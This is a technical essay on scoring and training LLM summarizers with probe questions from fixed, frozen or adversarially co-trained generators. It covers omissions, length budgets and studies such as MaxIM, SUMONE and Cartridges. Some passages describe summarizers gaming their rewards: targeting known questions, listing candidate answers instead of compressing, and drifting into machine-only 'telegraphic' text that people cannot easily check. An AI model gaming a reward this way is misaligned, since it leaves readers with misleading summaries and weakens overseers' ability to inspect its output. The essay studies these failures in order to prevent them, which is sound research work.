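# Testing summaries with moving questions: frozen and adversarially trained question generators

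## How questions are used to score and train a summarizer

Automatic summarization uses a computer to turn a long text into a shorter one that keeps what a reader needs. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind today's chatbots, now do much of this work. They condense news and research papers, keep running notes for other software, and draft clinical notes from consultations. Summaries are hard to check because they are supposed to leave things out, and two good summaries of the same article may share few phrases. One method is to ask questions about the original and count how many a reader can answer from the summary alone. Developers can report that count as a grade or train a model to raise it.

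We are concerned here with omissions, meaning source content that a reader would need but the summary lacks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three published audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that learns from older, clinician-written summaries which sentences of a hospital record doctors tend to keep, then flags those that an LLM summary dropped. Two clinicians reviewed the flags for 25 admissions and found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed. The true number could be higher, since they reviewed only flagged sentences.

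Asking a second LLM whether anything is missing works badly. Fox and colleagues tested eight LLM judge designs on pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, with 0.50 being chance. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, though the more sensitive of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission. A question about the source helps in much the same way as a listed fact, because it gives the checker something specific to look for.

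### The scoring loop

The summarizer, the model under test, reads a source document and writes a summary. A question generator then writes K probe questions about the source, each with its correct answer. The answerer, usually another model, tries to answer the questions using the summary, without seeing the source. A comparison step checks each reply against the correct answer. The simplest score is the fraction of the K questions answered correctly. In training, that score becomes the reward, which the training procedure tries to increase.

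Designs differ mostly in how they score the answers. *Less Is More* (2025) gives full credit for an exact match and partial credit for shared words, and keeps the answerer's weights frozen. *MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) uses five multiple-choice questions per research paper, each with four real options and a fifth for "insufficient information". A correct choice earns 1 point, the fifth option earns 0 and a wrong choice loses a third of a point, so blind guessing among the four real options averages zero. Without a rule like this, an answerer that guesses well makes a summary seem more informative than it is.

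An invented hospital record shows how the loop works and where it fails. A 71-year-old woman came in with pneumonia. Amoxicillin gave her a rash, so her doctors switched her to doxycycline and sent her home on it. They also cut her daily dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from 5 mg to 3 mg, and asked for another chest X-ray in six weeks. The summarizer writes: "Admitted with pneumonia. Rash on amoxicillin; discharged on doxycycline."

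| Probe question | Answer from the source | Answer from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What illness brought her to hospital? | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Which drug gave her a rash? | Amoxicillin | Amoxicillin |
| Which antibiotic did she take home? | Doxycycline | Doxycycline |
| When should she have another chest X-ray? | In six weeks | No answer |

The summary scores 3 out of 4, or 0.75, and the failed question reveals a real omission. But no question covers the change in her warfarin dose, which the summary also leaves out. Her family doctor could put her back on the old dose, yet a longer summary that mentioned the change would also have scored 0.75. All questions count equally, so a summary that left out the name of the home antibiotic but kept the X-ray date would get the same score. An invented sentence about her smoking wouldn't lower the score either, because none of the four questions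 is about smoking.

### From fill-in-the-blank questions to language models

Early versions needed a human summary to supply the questions. Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, started from CNN news stories and the short abstracts that people had written for them. They took a sentence of the abstract, blanked out a name or the main word, and asked for the missing word. A sentence about Ebola vaccine landing in Liberia, for instance, yielded blanks at "Ebola", "land" and "Liberia". Their summarizer was extractive, meaning that it picked words out of the article and wrote none of its own. The question part of its reward was the average log-probability that the answerer gave to the correct words:

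R = (1/K) × Σ log P(correct answer to question k | summary, question k)

Arumae and Liu added a bonus for sharing word pairs with the abstract, and penalties for choppy selection and for straying from a target length. On ROUGE, a family of measures that count word overlap with a human summary, the system scored 31.7 for single words, against 30.3 for the best earlier system in their comparison. Going from one question per article to five left overlap on the validation set flat or slightly lower. They attributed this to the short texts, since the model read only the first 100 words of each article. ROUGE is a limited test here because it compares the summary with the same abstracts that supplied the questions.

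A year later, the same pair ran a test with readers in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019). The model read up to 400 words, and the reward drew on up to ten questions per article. Online workers then filled in blanks about news stories, with the system's selections in bold type over the article. They got 62.3% right, against 53.7% with selections from a version trained without question rewards and 87.3% with the full human abstract. The gain from question rewards is real, but the sample was small (80 articles across four conditions), and the readers' questions came from human abstracts, as the training questions did. The system generally scored lower on word overlap than a leading abstractive summarizer, which composes its own sentences, but readers given that summarizer's summaries got only 52.3% right.

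Arumae and Liu also tested their answerer without any summary text. When the blank was a sentence's root word, often its main verb, the answerer scored 34.9% from the question alone and 44.9% with an ideal extract, so most of its score on those questions didn't depend on the summary. Names worked much better, with scores rising from 15.8% without the extract to 54.0% with it.

Questions drawn from a human abstract cover only what one editor thought worth keeping, and most documents have no abstract. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) instead draws its questions from the source article and uses the resulting scores as a reward for abstractive summaries. On a set of news summaries with human ratings, the answerer's confidence in the right answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the ratings for relevance, against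 0.18 for ROUGE, though neither figure is high. The change of source matters more for our purposes, because a question drawn from the full document can in principle be about anything in it.

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) returned to human reference summaries, but only for evaluation. Its metric, QAEval, picks noun phrases from the reference as answers, and a trained model writes a question for each. A second model answers from the summary under test, or returns nothing if it finds no answer. On a 2008 benchmark of 58 summarization systems, QAEval's ranking of the systems agreed with expert judgments slightly better than the ranking from the Pyramid Method, in which annotators match units of content by hand (0.76 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

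QAEval did less well on single summaries, where its correlation with the experts was at most 0.46, compared with 0.49 for plain word overlap. Deutsch and colleagues think this is because a single summary is scored on about 110 questions, while a whole system is scored on more than 5,000, enough for errors to average out. They traced the errors to the answerer, which was often wrong about whether a summary contained an answer, and to the marking. In one sample, exact matching accepted 30.5% of the answers, while a human checker accepted 84.3%. Such errors could make training rewards unreliable, because each reward is for a single summary and is often based on far fewer than 110 questions.

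LLMs have since come to fill every role in this process. In *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), LLMs write a summary and a 30-question quiz, and another LLM answers the quiz using only the summary. Its failures are returned to the LLM writers as comments for the next draft, and no model's weights change. *DischargeSim* (2025) uses a simulated patient as the answerer and tests it on a hospital discharge summary. The patient answered 83.38% of the questions with summaries from GPT-5-mini, the best summarizer, and 63% to 64% with those from the weakest models.

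Jeong and colleagues do change the summarizer's weights. Their summarizer reads a paper in pieces and updates a note of at most 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On 338 papers held out from training, prompting alone scored 31.3% under the marking rule above. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 54.4%, and adding rewards for informative, well-grounded notes raised it to 66.4%. Training on a question score can therefore raise that score substantially, even on documents the model has never seen. But the test questions were the same kind as the training questions, so these scores don't measure whether the notes would help someone with other questions.

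### What training does with the score

An LLM draws each next token from a set of probabilities, so it can produce many different summaries of one document. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several summaries, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better summaries more probable and the worse ones less probable. Suppose four summaries score 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so the first becomes more likely and the last less likely, while the middle two don't directly change the weights. Over thousands of documents, habits that tend to raise the score become common throughout the model's writing.

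*SUMONE* (2026) follows this recipe with a related score that measures how well a frozen model can rebuild hidden blocks of the original from the summary. It also deducts points for length, since a summarizer could otherwise do well by copying most of the source. This kind of length cap or penalty is called a budget, and it forces the summarizer to choose what to include.

The update contains no information about why a summary scored well. In the hospital record example, if every record in training comes with the same four questions, summaries that mention the X-ray date will score higher than those that don't, and the model will soon include it every time. None of the questions covers warfarin, so the model gets no reward for mentioning it. When the length limit is tight, training discourages mentioning it, because those words could be used for something that earns a point. The model ends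 up with perfect scores but leaves out what the questions miss. This is called targeting, which means including what the generator is likely to ask about in place of what readers need. It requires no intention to cheat, only a reward for including some facts and not others.

In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured what is lost by writing for a known question, without any reward training. They reduced short paragraphs to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences that an LLM judged necessary for one question. Accuracy on that question was 11.4 points higher than with random deletion. Accuracy on other questions about the same paragraphs did not detectably improve, and it was lower than with random deletion on those that relied on different sentences. In a paragraph about Pushkin, for example, the method kept two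 sentences on his early recognition and dropped the one on his transfer from the capital in 1820, which was needed to answer another question.

Summaries that LLMs wrote from scratch showed the same pattern. When Yao and colleagues asked two models to summarize for unknown later questions, the summaries beat random deletion on those questions by 7.6 and 10.9 points. When the models were given one question in advance, one fell 2.9 points below random deletion on the other questions, and the other's lead shrank to 0.9 points, which was not statistically detectable. This loss does not always occur. On clinical-trial reports, sentences chosen for one claim also helped with other claims. These models were also told the question, whereas a summarizer in training has to infer from its rewards which questions tend to come up.

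Models have exploited such openings in training. In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) first trained a text compressor on a question-answering reward, but switched to a different reward after finding that the model listed many possible answers instead of compressing the text. Training can also go wrong without an obvious exploit. In a second experiment, on long conversations, Jeong and colleagues rewarded notes for how accurately they captured the user's goals and preferences, as rated by another model. Training on that rating alone produced notes that scored 8.79 out of 10, yet an assistant that relied on them satisfied simulated users less than an assistant with no notes. This reward was a rating rather than a set of questions, but any score can diverge in the same way from the usefulness it is meant to measure.

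### Three ways to supply the questions

A developer who wants to avoid targeting can change where the questions come from. With a fixed list, someone writes the questions before training begins, so the summarizer gets the same ones each time it returns to a document. A frozen generator is a model that writes new questions for each document or training step, but its weights don't change. A co-trained generator also writes new questions, but training updates its weights and rewards it for exposing faults in the summarizer's current output. RLAC, an adversarial critic method for text and code, applies the same idea outside summarization. A co-trained generator could also earn reward by asking unfair questions, so it needs a validator, a check separate from the generator and summarizer that a question is fair and a claimed fault is real.

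People who agree that a fixed list of questions encourages a summarizer to target those questions disagree about the remedy. Some think fresh questions from a frozen generator are enough, because a summarizer that cannot predict the questions does best by keeping whatever a reader might ask about. Others think the generator has to train against the summarizer, because a frozen generator will keep missing the same kinds of content however many questions it writes. Sceptics of both approaches think a summarizer can learn the patterns in any generator's questions and will tailor its summaries to those patterns instead of to readers.

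## Why the contest needs a limit on length or information

All three views assume that the summarizer can't keep everything. Without a limit, it could copy the whole source. Every probe question has its answer somewhere in the source, so the copy would score as high as the answerer can manage against any question generator, frozen or co-trained. In the hospital example, copying the whole record would earn 4 out of 4 and also include the warfarin change. But the model wouldn't have selected anything, so a developer couldn't tell from the score whether it can pick out what the next doctor needs.

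Outputs do grow too long in practice. In early trials for *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries reached up to five times the target length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model that answers questions about sound recordings, whose responses grew without bound once the researchers removed the length penalty. Other rewards make outputs shorter. When the same researchers rewarded only the final answer, responses shrank almost to nothing, and in RLAC's tests a model trained against an unchanging critic learned to write shorter biographies. A plain question score encourages longer summaries, because an extra sentence can earn a point and rarely loses one.

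### Ten equal facts and room for four

In a hypothetical game, a document contains ten equally important facts, and the summary has room for four. The generator asks about one fact, and the summarizer earns 1 if the summary contains it and 0 if not.

Suppose first that the generator can't see the summary. If it asks about a random fact, every four-fact summary scores 0.4 on average, so no summary can do better. The summarizer can guarantee the same average by picking its four facts at random, because whichever fact the generator asks about then has a 0.4 chance of being included. Either player can lose by becoming predictable. If the generator only ever asks about the first five facts, a summarizer that learns this can target them, keeping four and scoring 0.8. If the summarizer always keeps the same four facts, a generator that learns this can ask only about the other six and reduce the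 score to 0.

Random questions train the summarizer to fill the space and word each fact briefly, because a three-fact summary earns only 0.3. They don't train it to prefer any particular four facts, because every set of four earns the same. That is fine if the facts are equally important, but in most documents they aren't.

If the generator reads the summary before asking, it asks about one of the six facts that are always missing, and the summarizer scores 0 whatever it wrote. An empty summary therefore scores the same as a full one. Because every summary of a document scores 0, training has no better summary to reinforce, so the summarizer learns nothing even though the generator has done its job perfectly.

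One fix is to weight the questions by importance. The ten facts could have weights from 10 down to 1, with the summarizer losing the weight of whichever omitted fact the generator asks about. A summary with the top four facts loses 6, while one that leaves out the most important fact loses 10, so the two get different training signals. The signal is still coarse, because only the most important omitted fact counts. A summary with the facts weighted 10, 8, 7 and 6 loses 9, the same as one with those weighted 10, 3, 2 and 1.

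The other repair is to average the score over several different questions. If the generator sees the summary and asks five questions, all five can be about the six missing facts, and the score is still 0. With eight questions, at least two must be about facts in the summary, so the score is at least 0.25. A real document has far more omissions than anyone could ask about, so it is more practical to draw at least some questions without looking at the summary. If the generator draws them in proportion to the weights, the average score is the share of total weight that the summary covers. That is 34/55, or 0.62, for the top four facts and 10/55, or 0.18, for the bottom four. Even with weights, two players that train in turn can keep reacting to each other's changes without settling.

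*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between an "oblivious" adversary, which picks its question without access to the summary, and an "adaptive" adversary, which reads the summary first. Its main theorem covers oblivious adversaries and questions drawn from a known distribution. The paper leaves the adaptive case as an open problem, so its theory offers no guarantee for a co-trained generator that reads each summary before asking.

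### Caps, penalties and charges for information

The simplest budget is a hard cap on tokens. It sets the same maximum length for every summary, so their scores are comparable, but it doesn't reward the summarizer for stopping early. When Jeong and colleagues raised their cap from 500 tokens to 800, the average final note grew from 497 tokens to 790, while accuracy rose by less than one point. A cap can also cut a summary off mid-sentence.

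A length penalty charges for each token instead. *SUMONE*, which trains a small model to condense the history of an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks in many steps), uses this reward:

R = Q − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

The training procedure computes Q by splitting the old history into blocks of about 512 tokens, hiding half of them, and having a frozen model rebuild the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible text. An LLM judge then scores how much of the original each rebuilt block recovers and how much of the rebuilt text the original supports. Q is the sum of those two scores, so it can reach 2. With λ at 0.1, the best of the four settings tested, a summary that fills its whole allowance loses only 0.1.

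The equal-facts game shows how a penalty differs from a cap. Suppose all ten facts fit within the maximum length, each one takes up a tenth of it, and each adds 0.1 to the average score. Adding a fact then raises the score by 0.1 and the penalty by 0.1 × λ. If λ is below 1, the summarizer should keep all ten facts, and if λ is above 1 it should keep none. No value of λ makes four the best number, because a penalty sets the deduction per token but doesn't fix the length. This can help when facts differ in value, since the summarizer keeps each fact that adds more to the score than its length subtracts, and so writes more about a dense document. But the developer has to choose λ well. In the *SUMONE* experiments, a λ of 0.01 gave needlessly long summaries. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the score on a web-search benchmark from 0.48 to 0.45, and on a test of long-term memory from 0.47 to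 0.38.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* rewards closeness to a target length:

R_len = exp(−|target length − summary length| / target length)

With a target of 100 tokens, a summary of 100 tokens scores 1 for length, one of 50 or 150 scores 0.61, and one of 500 scores 0.02. Counting tokens worked better than counting sentences, perhaps because limiting the number of sentences doesn't limit their length.

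None of these rules makes a summary good by itself. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) tested this with a frozen model that solves long mathematics problems and whose reasoning tends to go wrong as its working gets longer. Every few thousand tokens, a separate summarizer replaces the working with a short summary, from which the frozen model continues. The reward compares the probabilities the frozen model assigns to a set of sampled next steps after reading the summary and after reading the full working. The summarizer also receives a fixed penalty if it reaches its 512-token limit.

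On three years of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the untrained summarizer led to 55.3% accuracy, and training with the full reward raised this to 59.3%. When Cao and Xie trained on the length penalty alone, the summarizer learned to be brief but not what to keep. It almost never hit the limit and its typical summary shrank to 139 tokens, but accuracy fell to 48.1%.

Even with a budget, a summarizer can still copy part of the text. Cao and Xie found that the plain version of their reward strongly favored copying the end of the working, because the next few steps depend mostly on what came just before. They changed the reward to give more weight to the places where the full working predicts the next steps better than its last lines do. In a test with 64 multiplication problems in a row, copying the last 256 tokens led to 74.0% correct answers, slightly more than the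 untrained summarizer's 72.9%. The trained summarizer reached 82.2%. Probe questions could also favor copying if most of them concern one part of a document, such as the opening of a news story.

*SUMONE*'s reward has a different bias. Hiding blocks at random works much like asking questions at random, so a long program output counts for more than a one-line instruction from the user. This did little harm when agents used the summaries to continue their tasks. On the web-search benchmark, agents scored 0.48 with the summaries, at 22% of the cost of using the full history, and 0.52 with the full history. On a software-repair benchmark, they solved 59% of the tasks with the summaries and 63% with the full history. The gap was larger on the memory test, which consists of questions about past conversations, where the scores were 0.47 and 0.77. A summary can therefore be good enough for continuing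 a task but lack the answers to many specific questions.

The length penalty alone doesn't explain *SUMONE*'s gains. The researchers trained another version with the same penalty but replaced the rebuilding score with an LLM judge's rating of the summary. That version scored 0.41 on web search and 0.36 on the memory test, where the same small model scored 0.43 without training.

The limit could also apply to information instead of length. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits, but ordinary prose carries far less per token because much of it is predictable. A developer could count each token toward the limit according to how improbable it is under a standard language model. Padding would then use very little of the limit, and a dense string of codes would use a lot. Neither Jeong and colleagues nor *SUMONE* does this, but Jeong and colleagues penalize the summarizer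 for moving away from its starting model. This has a partly similar effect because it discourages text that is unlikely under the starting model.

### What any compact text must lose

Whatever form the budget takes, some questions will be unanswerable. Tirmazi and colleagues make this exact by treating the summary as a message. One person has the document and sends a single message without knowing the question. A second person must answer the question from that message. They prove that the smallest budget for answering a set of questions within a given error rate equals the length of the shortest message that lets the second person do the same. Computer scientists have already worked out that length for many kinds of question.

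One of their examples is a coding assistant that records which outside packages a project uses. The user later asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could name any package, so the summary has to identify the full set. Identifying N packages out of U possible ones takes at least N × log₂(U/N) bits. For 100 packages out of a million, that is about 1,330 bits, and no choice of wording can reduce it. Writing freely can still take fewer bits than selecting passages, which is how Arumae and Liu's early system worked. A writer can record exactly which of 1,024 known items a document mentions with one yes-or-no bit per item, or 1,024 bits in all. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that a method that can only select items may need 10,240 bits.

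Real summarizers lose more information than they have to. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service condense it. They explained in the instructions that every later question would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address, and the model then got 50.5% to 55.5% of the questions wrong, no better than guessing. At that size, even the best possible method would get about a quarter wrong, and a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this job, would get about a third wrong. With the full list still in view, the model got only 2% wrong. Its summaries described the sorts of address on the list, as a person might, which was useless for these questions. This is one service on one unusual task, so the size of the gap may be different for prose.

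Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, ran a test closer to the equal-facts game. They had a model compress 2,000 similar facts about drugs into 3,000 characters, then asked about some of them. It answered 40% correctly and answered that it lacked the rest. That rate can hardly hold for all 2,000 facts, since 3,000 characters would leave fewer than four for each of the 800 facts kept. Their other test better shows why importance matters. They placed 20 project rules, such as deploying only to servers in the European Union, in a long conversation. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the rules survived, but after three rounds only 46% did, and the model kept working confidently while breaking the rules it had lost.

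These limits affect how to interpret a question score. A score of 0.4 is poor if the budget has room for everything that matters, but it is the best possible score in the equal-facts game. A generator that asks about arbitrary details can lower any summarizer's score, and the low score may then reflect the budget more than the summarizer's choices.

### How MaxIM trains a summarizer under a cap

Jeong and colleagues combine a hard cap with a reward for information. Their summarizer gets up to 25 pieces of a research paper, about 500 tokens each, and can't go back to earlier pieces when it updates its note. The answerer that takes the multiple-choice test stays frozen, so the two models can't develop a private code together during training.

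The theory behind the method links lost information to lost reward. Let H be everything the summarizer has read, z the note, and Y what the answerer needs to know, such as the answers to the questions. The quantity I(Y; H | z) is the information about Y that a reader of the full text has and a reader of the note lacks. It is zero when the note is as good as the full text for those questions. Jeong and colleagues prove that

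average reward lost ≤ (√2 × R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(largest value of I(Y; H | z) at any step)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward at a step, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The theorem gives a reason to train for less lost information, but it can't predict scores. With the γ of 0.9 used in training, the bound is no better than the obvious worst case until the lost information falls below about 0.03 bits. The guarantee also covers only Y, so a note can satisfy the theorem and still omit something readers need if the chosen questions don't cover it.

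The cap puts a floor under the loss. A note of K tokens from a vocabulary of size |V| can hold only so much, so

lost information ≥ I(Y; H) − K × log|V| − log 2

and never less than zero. Jeong and colleagues use this to explain why scores rise with the cap and then level off. Taken literally, though, the floor is zero in their experiment. Five answers, each a letter from A to E, contain less than 12 bits, and a single token can carry more than that. The cap matters because the summarizer doesn't know the questions and has to prepare for many possible ones. The message game of Tirmazi and colleagues describes that situation better, since the sender there doesn't know the question either.

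Jeong and colleagues compute the reward with a scoring model that they train in advance and then freeze. The model estimates the probability of the right answers twice, once given the note and once given a placeholder saying that no summary is available. The reward is the first log-probability minus the second. If a note raises the probability of a right answer from 0.25 to 0.75, the reward is log 3, about 1.1. Without the subtraction, a useless note on an easy paper would score higher than a good note on a hard one. In a check before training, the subtraction raised the correlation between this score and the answerer's results from 0.05 to 0.32, which is still modest.

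Like the question score in the hospital example, this reward doesn't penalize invented statements. The answers take up only part of the note, and the summarizer can fill the rest with plausible text that the source doesn't contain. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a second reward to discourage invention. The scoring model estimates how probable each token of the new note is, given the previous note and the latest piece of text, and compares that with its probability given neither. Statements taken from the paper raise the reward because they become much more probable when the scoring model is given the paper, while invented statements add nothing or lower it slightly. The reverse comparison, which measures how well the note predicts the paper, wouldn't work, because adding false sentences to true ones need not make the prediction worse.

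The second reward helped, though not everywhere in the way the theory suggests. In simulated conversations, where notes track what a user wants, removing it raised the share of statements in the notes that contradicted the record from 4.27% to 6.48%. On research papers, invented statements were already rare, and the full method produced slightly more contradictions (1.06%) than training without the second reward (0.56%). But removing that reward lowered accuracy on the papers by about 15 points, to 51.5%, which is worse than training with the task reward alone. On the papers, the second reward seems to have helped mainly by getting the summarizer to keep more information.

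Timing also mattered. Jeong and colleagues fade out both information rewards about halfway through training, so that the later stages depend only on the answerer's score. When they left the information rewards on throughout, accuracy was only 57.1%. When they used the information rewards without the answerer's score, the notes contained the most supported statements of any version (63, against 54 for the full method), but the facts were less well chosen and accuracy was 50.3%.

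The questions needed repair before they could be used to test summaries. At first, the answerer could pick the right option 67.5% of the time with no summary, partly because right answers tended to differ in length from wrong ones. Jeong and colleagues rewrote the wrong options to within 10% of the right one's length and shuffled the order, which cut the figure to 27.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The "insufficient information" option was also necessary. Without it, every method scored between 87.7% and 94.0%, because knowing a paper's topic was enough to rule out most wrong options.

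With that option in place, the differences are large:

| Token cap | Prompting alone | MaxIM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0% | 34.3% |
| 300 | 22.4% | 50.1% |
| 500 | 31.3% | 66.4% |
| 800 | 38.9% | 67.0% |

At a cap of 500, nearly all of the gain comes from the answerer declining less often, 32% of the time instead of 68%. Under the marking rule, about 98% of the extra answers must have been right, a higher share than when the answerer had to guess. This suggests that the trained notes don't merely sound more conclusive.

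The advantage also held for material from early in a paper. When all the questions came from the third to seventh pieces, so that the answers had to stay in the note through 13 to 22 later rewrites, Jeong and colleagues recorded 48.6% for the full method, 32.2% for training on the task reward alone and 17.4% for prompting. The benefit was much smaller in the simulated conversations, where an assistant with the trained notes scored 8.63 out of 10 for user satisfaction and one with no notes scored 8.58.

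### Text that only a model can read

A summarizer can meet a token budget by packing its text more tightly. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes a format called BabelTele, which strings together words from several languages, emojis and arrows. People find it hard to read, but LLMs still recovered much of the content in a small test with 30 questions. A summarizer trained only to inform another model could end up writing like this.

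Jeong and colleagues found that their own reward pushed notes in this direction. The second reward compares a note's probability with and without the source, so part of it grows as the scoring model finds the note less probable without the source. When they trained without the answerer's score, the notes eventually drifted towards what they call "telegraphic strings". Restoring that score and fading out the information rewards removes the incentive that comes from the scoring model, but not the incentive to save space, which any question score creates under a tight cap.

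One way to keep summaries readable under a length limit is to reward fluency. *The Summary Loop* (2021), a forerunner of *SUMONE*, blanks out important words in the source and rewards a short summary for helping another model fill them in. It also scores the summary's fluency. The drawback is that words that make a sentence readable take up room that could hold another fact.

Another option is to limit information, measured in bits. BabelTele has roughly ten times the perplexity of ordinary text, a standard measure of how hard text is for a language model to predict. This adds about 3.3 bits per token, so a limit in bits would cancel much of BabelTele's saving. But rare drug names and exact doses, which a clinical note needs, would also use up more of the limit.

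Testing summaries on several answerers is a weaker safeguard. The summaries in *SUMONE* worked with five different LLMs, so they don't depend on a code that only one model understands. But if most LLMs can read dense text, agreement among them doesn't show that a person could, so a discharge summary has to be tested on human readers. Dense text may be acceptable in notes that pass between programs, although people would find it harder to check those notes for omissions.

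## The case for fresh questions from a frozen generator

If a summarizer with a tight budget gets the same four questions every time it summarizes the hospital record, and none of them covers the warfarin change, it can omit that change every time without penalty. It can't memorize questions that a frozen generator hasn't produced yet, so it has to prepare for any question the generator might produce.

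Freezing the generator also keeps scores comparable throughout training. If the average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the summaries have become better at answering this generator's questions, because only the summarizer has changed. When both models train, a falling score could mean worse summaries or harder questions. A frozen generator isn't rewarded when the summarizer fails, so training doesn't push it towards trick questions or trivia. A developer can read a few hundred of its questions before training, correct its instructions if the questions are poor, and rely on that check throughout training.

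### How often a rare fact comes up

Suppose that 2% of the generator's questions about the hospital record concern the warfarin change, that each question is an independent draw, and that the generator asks five per visit. The chance that a fixed list of five includes the change is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

Nine times in ten the list misses it, and then no amount of further training on that record will reward the summarizer for keeping it. With fresh questions, 20 visits bring 100 draws, and the chance that at least one of them concerns warfarin is

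1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The same sum for other facts shows where fresh questions help:

| Share of questions about the fact | Chance that a fixed list of five includes it | Chance that it comes up in 20 visits with fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | over 99% |
| 2% | 10% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

The advantage comes from using many different questions, even if they are all written in advance. A developer who wrote 100 questions beforehand and used five per visit would get the same 87%. Training on many documents also narrows the difference between fresh and fixed questions. If 1,000 patient records each contain a dose change and each has its own fixed list of five questions, about 96 of the lists will ask about the change, and the summarizer can learn from those records to keep dose changes in general. Fresh questions therefore matter most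 when a summarizer is trained many times on the same small set of documents.

Asking about a fact once doesn't guarantee that the summarizer learns to keep it. A fact with a 2% chance of coming up in each draw appears only twice on average in 100 draws, and each time the summarizer can learn from the reward only if some of the sampled summaries mention the fact and others don't. Scores are also noisy, since a summary that could answer 60% of everything the generator might ask will score either 40% or 80% on five questions about half the time. That noise averages out over many visits, whereas a gap in a fixed list of questions is permanent. But averaging doesn't remove the generator's preferences, so the summary that scores best in the long run is still the one that suits this generator.

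### A model that quizzes itself

Fresh questions from a frozen model have worked well on a related problem, compressing a document into numbers instead of text. As an LLM processes a document, it stores sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token and uses them when it generates text. This store, the KV cache, grows with the document. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a text of 128,000 tokens, it takes up 84 GB. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a much smaller store, called a cartridge, trained separately for each collection of text.

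Their method starts by taking a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the collection and picking one of five general kinds of instruction, such as to ask a question, request a summary or propose a practical use for the information. One copy of the model reads the passage and the instruction and writes a question or request. A second copy reads the passage without the instruction and answers. The trainer then runs the same exchange through the model with the cartridge in place of the passage, and compares the two sets of predictions:

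loss = Σ D_KL( P(next token | passage, exchange so far) ‖ P(next token | cartridge, exchange so far) )

The sum runs over the tokens of the exchange. D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. The trainer adjusts the numbers in the cartridge to reduce the loss, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and repeats this with other passages. When Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the effect of more training, they never reused an exchange, and quality kept improving as training continued.

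Across Eyuboglu and colleagues' benchmarks, cartridges matched the quality of having the full text available while using 38.6 times less memory on average. When the researchers trained a cartridge to reproduce the text instead of using questions, it did so almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then handled other kinds of request badly. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one raised accuracy on a set of clinical records from 43.6% to 48.4%, and a translation score based on a grammar textbook from 24.1 to 32.0, but made no significant difference on research papers. These comparisons support varied questions over raw text and over a single kind of prompt, but they don't isolate the effect of drawing new questions instead of reusing old ones.

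A cartridge also differs from a summary in ways that limit the comparison. Only the model can read a cartridge, so a person has to check it for omissions by asking questions. A cartridge is also easier to train, because its loss compares predictions at every token and directly indicates how to adjust each number, while a summarizer gets only one score for a whole text. Finally, a cartridge serves one collection, while a summarizer has to learn to summarize documents it has never seen. Fresh questions should help most with a cartridge, because training revisits the same collection thousands of times.

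### What the questions missed

A year later, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, examined what such questions cover. They trained nine cartridges on company earnings reports from FinQA, a benchmark whose questions require arithmetic on reported figures. For every number in a report, they measured the share of training examples that reproduced it. In a Lockheed Martin report, 80 of the 92 examples repeated a sentence from the commentary about operating profit falling by $264 million. The net sales figures in the accompanying table each appeared in only 3% to 5% of the examples, and the model failed all four test questions that needed those figures.

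Given that result, the 87% in the earlier arithmetic seems too high. The sales figures came up around three to five times each, and training went through the examples 80 times, yet the cartridge didn't retain the figures well enough to use. In a sample of 28 answers, 13 of the 15 correct ones relied on numbers that all appeared in at least a quarter of the examples. So did 6 of the 13 wrong ones, so frequent coverage didn't guarantee a correct answer. In one case, the cartridge had kept the returns of two stock indexes equally often, and the model used the wrong one. A text summary can state a figure after far fewer examples, because the summarizer only has to copy it from the source, so a quarter shouldn't be read as a threshold for summarizers.

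More questions from the same generator wouldn't have solved the problem. Twenty times as many would have mentioned both the sales figures and the fall in profit twenty times as often, and the two would still have competed for the same space. Freezing the generator kept it from getting worse, but also preserved its bias toward prose over tables and the mistakes it had made from the start. Of the 688 different numbers in the training examples, 281 came from the reports, 345 were calculated or rounded from reported figures, and 62 were made up.

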